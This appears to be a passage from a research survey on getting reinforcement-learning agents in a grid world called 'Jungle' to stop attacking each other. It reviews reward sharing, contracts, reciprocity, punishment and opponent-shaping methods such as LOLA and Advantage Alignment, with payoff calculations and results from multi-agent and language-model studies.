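Coins is the closest to Jungle. Two agents collect coins, each of which belongs to one of them. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was theirs, so taking it is negative-sum. The one-step threshold is w = 1/2, the same as for an attack away from food in Jungle. Agents earned little more than half of the best return at w = 0.25 and almost all of it at w = 0.5. At the threshold, an agent should be indifferent between taking the other agent's coin and leaving it, but the owner may collect a coin that is left, which favours leaving it. The one-step calculation predicts the change well here, which is some reason to trust it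 in Jungle.

In Clean Up, agents at w = 0.5 earned almost twice as much as agents with a common reward, which supports the idea that too much sharing hurts learning. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for an agent to see what its own actions contribute and lets lazy agents earn rewards from the work of others. Willis and colleagues also got their best results in both of their dilemmas when agents kept as much self-interest as the dilemma allowed. But Gift Refinement, where agents can triple the value of a token by giving it away, needed a fully common reward, so the best value of w depends on the game.

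*SocialJax* also tests social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone prefers to divide rewards. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward if the actual angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of others / own reward),

differs from it. A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° aims for equal rewards, and 90° is altruistic. In Coins, the return rose from 12 at 0° to 160 at 45° and hardly changed after that. In Clean Up, it was still only 51 at 45° but reached 1,411 at 90°.

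The angle would need adjusting for Jungle, where rewards can be negative. The ratio of two agents' rewards is 1/1 if both eat and −2/−2 if they attack each other. The formula gives both outcomes an angle of 45°, so an agent aiming for equality would value attacking each other as much as both eating.

### Payments and contracts

Agents can also reward each other for particular actions instead of sharing everything they earn. The simplest method, gifting, gives each agent an extra action that transfers some of its reward to another. In Jungle, an agent beside food earns only 1 point per meal, so giving all of it to a neighbour would only match the extra point the neighbour gets by attacking. An agent away from food has nothing to give. Withholding gifts is therefore not enough to deter attacks, and the attacker must also lose reward.

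*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) analyses MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires a token worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. In Jungle, that minimum is 1 point beside food and 2 points away from it, so a token tuned for agents beside food would be too small for agents elsewhere. The paper proposes DRIVE, which bases incentives on the differences between agents' rewards instead of a fixed value. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating when the researchers rescaled all the rewards, whereas LIO's learned incentives stopped working.

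A binding contract goes further. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a rule for transferring reward, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Suppose that agents in Jungle agreed that an attacker must pay its victim 2.5 points. The payoff matrix beside food would become:

| First agent's reward, second agent's reward | Second agent eats | Second agent attacks |
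|---|---|---|
| **First agent eats** | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **First agent attacks** | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, eating is better than attacking whatever the other agent does. Both agents would accept the contract, since without it they would attack each other and get −2 each. The payment is also more than the 2 points an attack earns away from food, so agents have no reason to attack there either.

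Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every stable outcome between rational agents maximizes the group's total reward. The proof assumes that all agents see the full state, which they don't in Jungle. It also assumes that only one agent can propose a contract, and that agent can keep the entire gain for itself. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to much higher total rewards than selfish learning in most games, but the researchers had to design the types of contract by hand.

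The best recent evidence for contracts comes from language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents in four social dilemmas with several mechanisms for supporting cooperation. Scores range from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
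| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, the score with contracts rose to almost 1. The experiments used small matrix games with known payoffs, so a contract could refer directly to each player's action. In Jungle, someone would have to observe who attacked whom and enforce the payment.

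### Who would agree to share?

One objection to reward sharing is that it assumes away the conflict of interest. A developer who trains all the agents can change their rewards, but when the agents have different owners, each owner has a reason to let the other agents share their rewards while its own agent keeps all of its own. LToS doesn't solve this problem, because Yi and colleagues train every high-level policy to maximize the group's total reward. Their results show that agents with this common goal can learn how to divide rewards, but don't show that self-interested agents would choose to.

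Willis and colleagues instead treat sharing as a commitment that agents make in advance. In Jungle, such an agreement would raise the rewards of two agents beside food from −2 to 1. Each would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so the commitment has to be binding. Requiring everyone's consent helps, because an agent that refuses can't benefit from the restraint of those that accept. But with 20 agents, a single refusal would prevent the agreement.

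Sharing also requires agents to know each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) relaxes this requirement by having each agent use a model of its own rewards to predict what another agent is experiencing. This should suit Jungle, where all agents have the same reward table. An agent that has lost 4 points to an attack could learn to predict the same loss for its victims. It would still need to have been attacked first, and its objective would need to give weight to the victim's predicted loss.

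### Can a selfish newcomer exploit the sharers?

Sharing rewards removes the reason to attack only for agents that train on the shared reward. A newcomer that trains only on its own reward still gains by attacking a peaceful agent that doesn't leave or hit back.

Experiments on other games also show that one selfish agent can do a lot of damage, but the results differ on whether that agent benefits. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that an agent always earned more with a selfish policy than with a cooperative one, however many of the others cooperated. In a similar game, Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns by picking the last apples in each patch. It would have earned more by cooperating if everyone else did, because the apples would have kept growing. Agents in Jungle have less of this incentive to cooperate,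 because food doesn't run out and an attack brings an immediate reward.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that "our guilty agents are quite exploitable". Guilt, a penalty for earning more reward than others, produced cooperation only when a large part of the group had it. An agent with this penalty doesn't defend itself against one without it.

LToS agents might be harder to exploit, because a sharing agent refrains from attacking only if it receives part of its victim's loss, and a newcomer that shares nothing passes none on. For an agent that keeps half its reward, attacking the newcomer is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0.5 for eating. The low-level policy takes incoming shares as an input, so it could in principle learn to attack only agents that don't share. Agents trained with fixed shares would have no chance to learn this, because every neighbour in training gave them the same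 share.

Yi and colleagues tested LToS only in groups where every agent used it. To test how these agents fare with a newcomer that doesn't share its reward, one could train 19 agents with LToS and one on its own reward, then put them on the same board without further learning. If the newcomer earned more than it would by eating peacefully, the LToS agents would be exploitable. If they attacked it until it earned less, it would be worse off for not sharing, but the fighting would also lower the group's total reward.

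## Whether reciprocity and punishment can deter attacks

A newcomer that shares no reward with the other agents may still avoid attacking them if its victims retaliate. Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have behaved, for example by eating peacefully beside a peaceful neighbour and attacking one that attacks. Unlike reward sharing, it works through each agent's own reward, so the agents don't have to agree to it.

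### When retaliation makes an attack unprofitable

Suppose two agents stay side by side at their food, and each eats until the other attacks, then attacks forever. Peace earns an agent R = 1 in every step. Attacking earns T = 2 once and P = −2 in every later step. Eating is at least as good if

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For punishment to deter attacks, the discount factor must be at least (2 − 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4 beside food and at least 1/2 away from food, where R = 0. Jungle's discount factor is 0.96, far above both thresholds.

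Since T − P = h, the condition can also be written as γ ≥ (g − f)/h, which is the same as the minimum weight an agent must give its neighbour's reward. An agent that expects retaliation weights the harm it does by γ, because it expects to suffer the same harm one step later.

A single hit in return can deter an attack without permanent war. If the attacker goes back to eating and the victim hits it once, the attacker gains 1 point and then loses 4, so the threshold discount factor is still 1/4. At a discount factor of 0.96, a guaranteed hit deters an attack beside food if it comes within 33 steps, and an attack away from food if it comes within 16.

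A known final step would weaken the argument, because nobody can retaliate after it, but agents in Jungle do not observe the time. A bigger problem is that constant mutual attack is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and agents may learn that instead.

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't lead ordinary learners to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Cooperation can be sustained in this game if the discount factor is at least 1/2, and they used 0.96, as in Jungle. Over 50 runs, agents that each followed the gradient of their own return still averaged −1.98.

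### Why agents in Jungle may not find this solution

An agent's view in Jungle doesn't show past attacks, so the agent needs some form of memory to follow the policy "attack only those who attacked me".

Memory alone doesn't deter attacks if the victim can't tell the other agents apart. If a victim remembers the attack but later hits one of the 19 other agents at random, the attacker expects to lose only 4/19 ≈ 0.21 points, much less than it gained.

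An agent's neighbours also change quickly as agents move, according to Jiang and colleagues. To deter an attack, the victim's chance of hitting back on the next step must be at least 26 per cent beside food, as before, or 52 per cent away from it. Agents at neighbouring eating places could easily meet this condition, but agents that cross paths once may not.

Finally, an attacker can walk away. The table shows what an attack is worth to an agent beside food, depending on what happens next. Eating peacefully is worth 25.

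| After one attack, the attacker | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Fights the victim forever | −46 |
| Escapes unhurt but never eats again | 2 |
| Escapes unhurt and walks two steps to another safe meal | 24.1 |
| Escapes unhurt and walks one step to another safe meal | 25.04 |
| Stays and eats, with no retaliation | 26 |

The ability to leave removes nearly all of the deterrent, though an attacker still loses time walking to new food. An agent that is only passing by would have had to keep walking anyway, so stopping to attack earns it 2 points and delays its next meal by one step.

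The victim can hit the attacker as it leaves only if the simulator resolves attacks before moves. After that, the victim can't catch an attacker that keeps moving away, because both move one cell per step.

Reputation could help where victims rarely meet their attackers again, because other agents could retaliate instead. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that meet a random partner in each step and share assessments of one another through a social network. It tests them in a donation game and in the Coin Game, a two-player grid world described below. But reputation may encourage cooperation less than repeated play with the same partner. In the language-model experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, it led to less cooperation, though players in repeated play could also see everyone's past actions, which agents in Jungle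 can't.

### Punishment that pays the punisher

Punishing an attacker often reduces the punisher's own reward, so a self-interested agent would rather let others do it. In Jungle, however, a victim beside food earns 2 points by hitting back and 1 by eating, so the threat to retaliate is credible, at least while the attacker is within reach.

Stopping retaliation is harder. A hit earns the attacker's network +2 and takes 4 points from the victim, whether it was justified or unprovoked. Suppose two agents beside food play tit-for-tat, which means starting peacefully and then copying the other's last action. If one attacks by accident, the two then take turns attacking each other.

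| Step | First agent | Second agent | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks by accident | Eats | 2, −3 |
| 2 | Eats | Attacks | −3, 2 |
| 3 | Attacks | Eats | 2, −3 |

Each agent now averages −0.5 points per step instead of 1, until another accident breaks the pattern. A more forgiving agent could hit back only 30 per cent of the time. That would still deter attacks beside food, since 0.3 × 0.96 × 4 ≈ 1.15 points is more than the 1 point gained. An accident would then lead to only 0.43 further hits on average. Away from food, an agent would need to hit back at least 52 per cent of the time, so an accident would lead to at least one further hit on average.

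A victim loses points by punishing an attacker that has moved away. If it walks three steps to the attacker, hits it once and walks back, it gives up six meals and earns 1 extra point from the hit, a net loss of 5. Self-interested agents should therefore retaliate readily against a neighbouring attacker but seldom chase one that has left.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, tested agents in CleanUp-lite, their two-player version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up. Either agent can sanction the other by "zapping" it, which freezes it for several steps and earns the zapper nothing directly. Agents trained with a method that takes the other agent's learning into account zapped less as training went on, divided the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. The result held across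 five training runs. The experiment compared learning methods rather than games with and without zapping, so it doesn't show how much the sanction contributed.

A designer could instead fine attackers. If the simulator detects an attack with probability q, a fine F deters attacks beside food when qF > 1 and away from food when qF > 2. If it detects one attack in four, the fine would have to exceed 8 points to deter attacks in both places. If it detects every attack, the fine lowers g, so agents no longer face the dilemma and don't learn to handle it.

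Agents could also misuse the power to fine each other. Chelărescu (2021) warns in *Deception in Social Learning* that an agent that can change others' rewards can manipulate them into acting against their own interests. In Jungle, for example, an agent could fine its neighbours for eating near it and keep the food for itself.

### The Coin Game and LOLA

Most research on reciprocity between learning agents uses two-player games. The closest of these to Jungle is the Coin Game, which has the same rewards as Coins in the reward-sharing experiments. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid that is usually 3 by 3. When an agent takes a coin of the other agent's color, it gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2, so the harm is twice the gain, as in a Jungle attack. Agents retaliate by taking the other's coins, so retaliation also earns points.

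Altmann and colleagues calculate that agents average 0.5 points per coin if both take only their own colour, and 0 if both try to take every coin. By the same reasoning, if one agent tries to take every coin while the other takes only its own colour, the first averages 0.75 and the second −0.25. (Altmann and colleagues print 1.5 instead of 0.75, but an agent can't gain more than 1 point from a coin.) Permanent retaliation then supports cooperation if the discount factor per coin is at least (0.75 − 0.5)/0.75 = 1/3, which is between Jungle's two thresholds.

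The Coin Game is easier in other ways. An agent always has the same partner, neither can leave, and a coin's colour shows which agent is harmed if the other takes it. Foerster and colleagues also gave their agents recurrent networks, which let them remember earlier events.

Their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), was the first to shape an opponent's learning in this way. An ordinary learner changes its network weights θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent's weights θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent aims to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the other agent has taken one learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Its update is

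θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η are step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to the two agents' weights. The first gradient is the ordinary update. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the other agent's weights would affect this agent's return. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how this agent's policy affects the direction in which the other learns. In Jungle, the term could favour retaliation because it teaches a neighbour that attacks don't pay.

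In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents earned an average reward of −1.06, close to the −1 for full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins they collected were their own colour, while ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when LOLA agents had to estimate the other agent's policy from its actions instead of having access to its weights.

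LOLA has other weaknesses. *COLA* (2022) criticizes LOLA for treating the opponent as an ordinary learner even when the opponent also uses LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to a similar problem, in which both agents push ahead because each expects the other to adjust. Later methods repaired particular faults. For example, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) aims to make the update depend on a policy's behavior rather than on how the network encodes the policy.

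### Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* (2024) avoids simulating the other agent's weight update. It assumes that the opponent chooses actions according to their Q-values, which an agent can influence through its own behaviour. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, turned this idea into a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average prospects in the same situation. For two agents, the method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

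A₁(t) + βγ · [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum covers earlier steps k and β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the term favours actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has done worse than expected, it favours actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose an attack in Jungle has an advantage of 1 for the attacker and −4 for the victim, and β is 1. If the attacker did 1 point better than expected in the previous step, the adjusted value is 1 − 0.96² × 4 ≈ −2.7, so training discourages the attack. If the attacker did 4 points worse than expected because its neighbour had hit it, the value is 1 + 0.96² × 16 ≈ 15.7, so training strongly encourages retaliation. If the attacker did as well as expected, the extra term is zero, so only the expected retaliation can keep it from attacking.

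In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, with a penalty of 3 instead of 2, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected couldn't exploit them.

The prisoner's dilemma result has been hard to repeat. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because no code was available for that experiment. None of their six training runs met the target they had set in advance. *LOQA*'s method passed in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the settings in the released code. Lee and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and a rebuilt version may differ from the original, but the failures are a reason for caution about the result.

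### Learning from a history of play

Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, doesn't need the other agent's weights or learning rule. It treats a series of games as one long episode, so an agent can observe how its partner's behaviour changes from game to game. The partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, which means that an action in one game can affect all the later ones. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with

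(reward in the rest of this game + reward in later games, summed over the batch)/B.

Learning-aware agents trained only against ordinary learners learned to extort them, getting them to cooperate while cooperating less themselves. Two learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other when their training group also included ordinary learners, but defected when it contained only learning-aware agents. In the mixed group, the ordinary learners gave agents an incentive to influence their partners, and the other learning-aware agents made extortion hard to sustain.

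Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with a simpler set-up. Their agents remembered every earlier round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed policies. Agents learned to cooperate across ten training runs, but they defected when they trained without the fixed policies or when the researchers told them what kind of partner they had. With that information, they didn't need to infer a partner's policy from its behaviour, so they never developed the responsiveness that lets agents influence each other. Recognising individuals may still be useful in Jungle, where an agent has to know which neighbour hit it before it can reciprocate.

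An agent can also influence a partner's learning in order to exploit it. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns its update rule by playing many series of games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner ended up cooperating with a DUOS agent in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4 per cent. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. A population of DUOS agents might therefore avoid attacking each other but still exploit simpler agents.

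### Methods with tit-for-tat built in

Researchers can also program reciprocity directly. Wang and colleagues train one cooperative and one selfish policy in advance, then mix them in different proportions. A recurrent network estimates how cooperative the opponent is from its recent moves, and the agent responds with a slightly more cooperative mixture. This generosity could help end feuds like the one between two tit-for-tat agents.

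In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), agents learn both a cooperative and a hostile policy while they play. Each agent predicts how the other will respond, then uses its own Q-function to estimate the outcome's value from the other's position. The cooperative policy adds that estimate to the agent's own value, and the hostile policy subtracts it. Morri and colleagues report that a single agent switching between the two policies can teach ordinary learners to cooperate. This approach would suit Jungle because every agent has the same reward table. By the one-step calculation, a weight above 1/4 on the other's value would prevent attacks beside food.

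### Language models

Opponent shaping has recently spread to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of the subject, trains one model to influence, through interaction alone, how another learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained several open models on three two-player dilemmas: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three, even though they had started out more cooperative. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that hadn't been trained on these games.

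Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, partly because the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of weights. The models earned more together and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. Training requires access to both agents' rewards because it uses the other agent's advantages, but the finished model plays without them.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that reciprocates with copies of itself may still fail with agents it has not trained with. Duque and colleagues tested this in Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player game from the Melting Pot test suite in which agents can overpick apples. Five copies of the trained agent played with two unfamiliar exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63. The best of the other methods scored 0.94, and agents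 trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39.

This is good evidence that Advantage Alignment can cope with selfish strangers better than pure reward sharing. But the score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The agents also kept more apple bushes alive, and the test doesn't separate the effect of reciprocity from that of careful picking.

Lee and colleagues' Coin Game tournament is closer to Jungle. Each pairing of five methods played 16 short games on a board with one coin of each colour. Taking one's own coin adds 1 point to the pair's total, and taking the other agent's coin subtracts 1. The total was negative in nine of the ten pairings, so agents in those pairings took each other's coins more often than their own. SHAPER, a method that trains against ordinary learners, won the tournament with 0.334 points per step, but every pair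 that included it had a negative total.

Some methods may need more time. Reciprocator, for example, takes about 25 games to show an effect in its original paper. DUOS learned almost like an ordinary learner in this game, so the tournament wasn't a strong test of its ability to shape other agents. Still, the tournament shows that two agents designed to influence their partners won't necessarily cooperate when they meet.

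### From two agents to twenty

None of the papers behind the methods in this table reports a test in Jungle.

| Method | What it uses to respond to others | Most agents in one game |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The other's weights, or an estimate of its policy | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Recent observations | 2 |
| Advantage Alignment | The others' advantages during training | 7 |
| COALA-PG | A history of several games | 2 |
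| Morri and colleagues' method | The other's actions | 2 |
| Weis and colleagues' method | The history of the current game | 2 |
| DUOS | Its own experience and payoffs | 2 |

Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and can direct the punishment at that player. In Jungle, an attack hits exactly one agent, so a victim can punish its attacker without harming others. But it first has to work out which neighbour attacked it and recognise that neighbour later.

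Advantage Alignment, the only method in the table tested on more than two agents, doesn't by itself direct retaliation at the attacker. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which multiplies each other agent's current advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, then adds the results. That sum reflects how well the agent has done, but not who helped or harmed it. If one neighbour attacks an agent in Jungle, the extra term therefore favours hurting every other agent within reach, including those that have never attacked. To target only the attacker, the method would need a separate sum for each neighbour, covering only the gains and losses that neighbour had caused.
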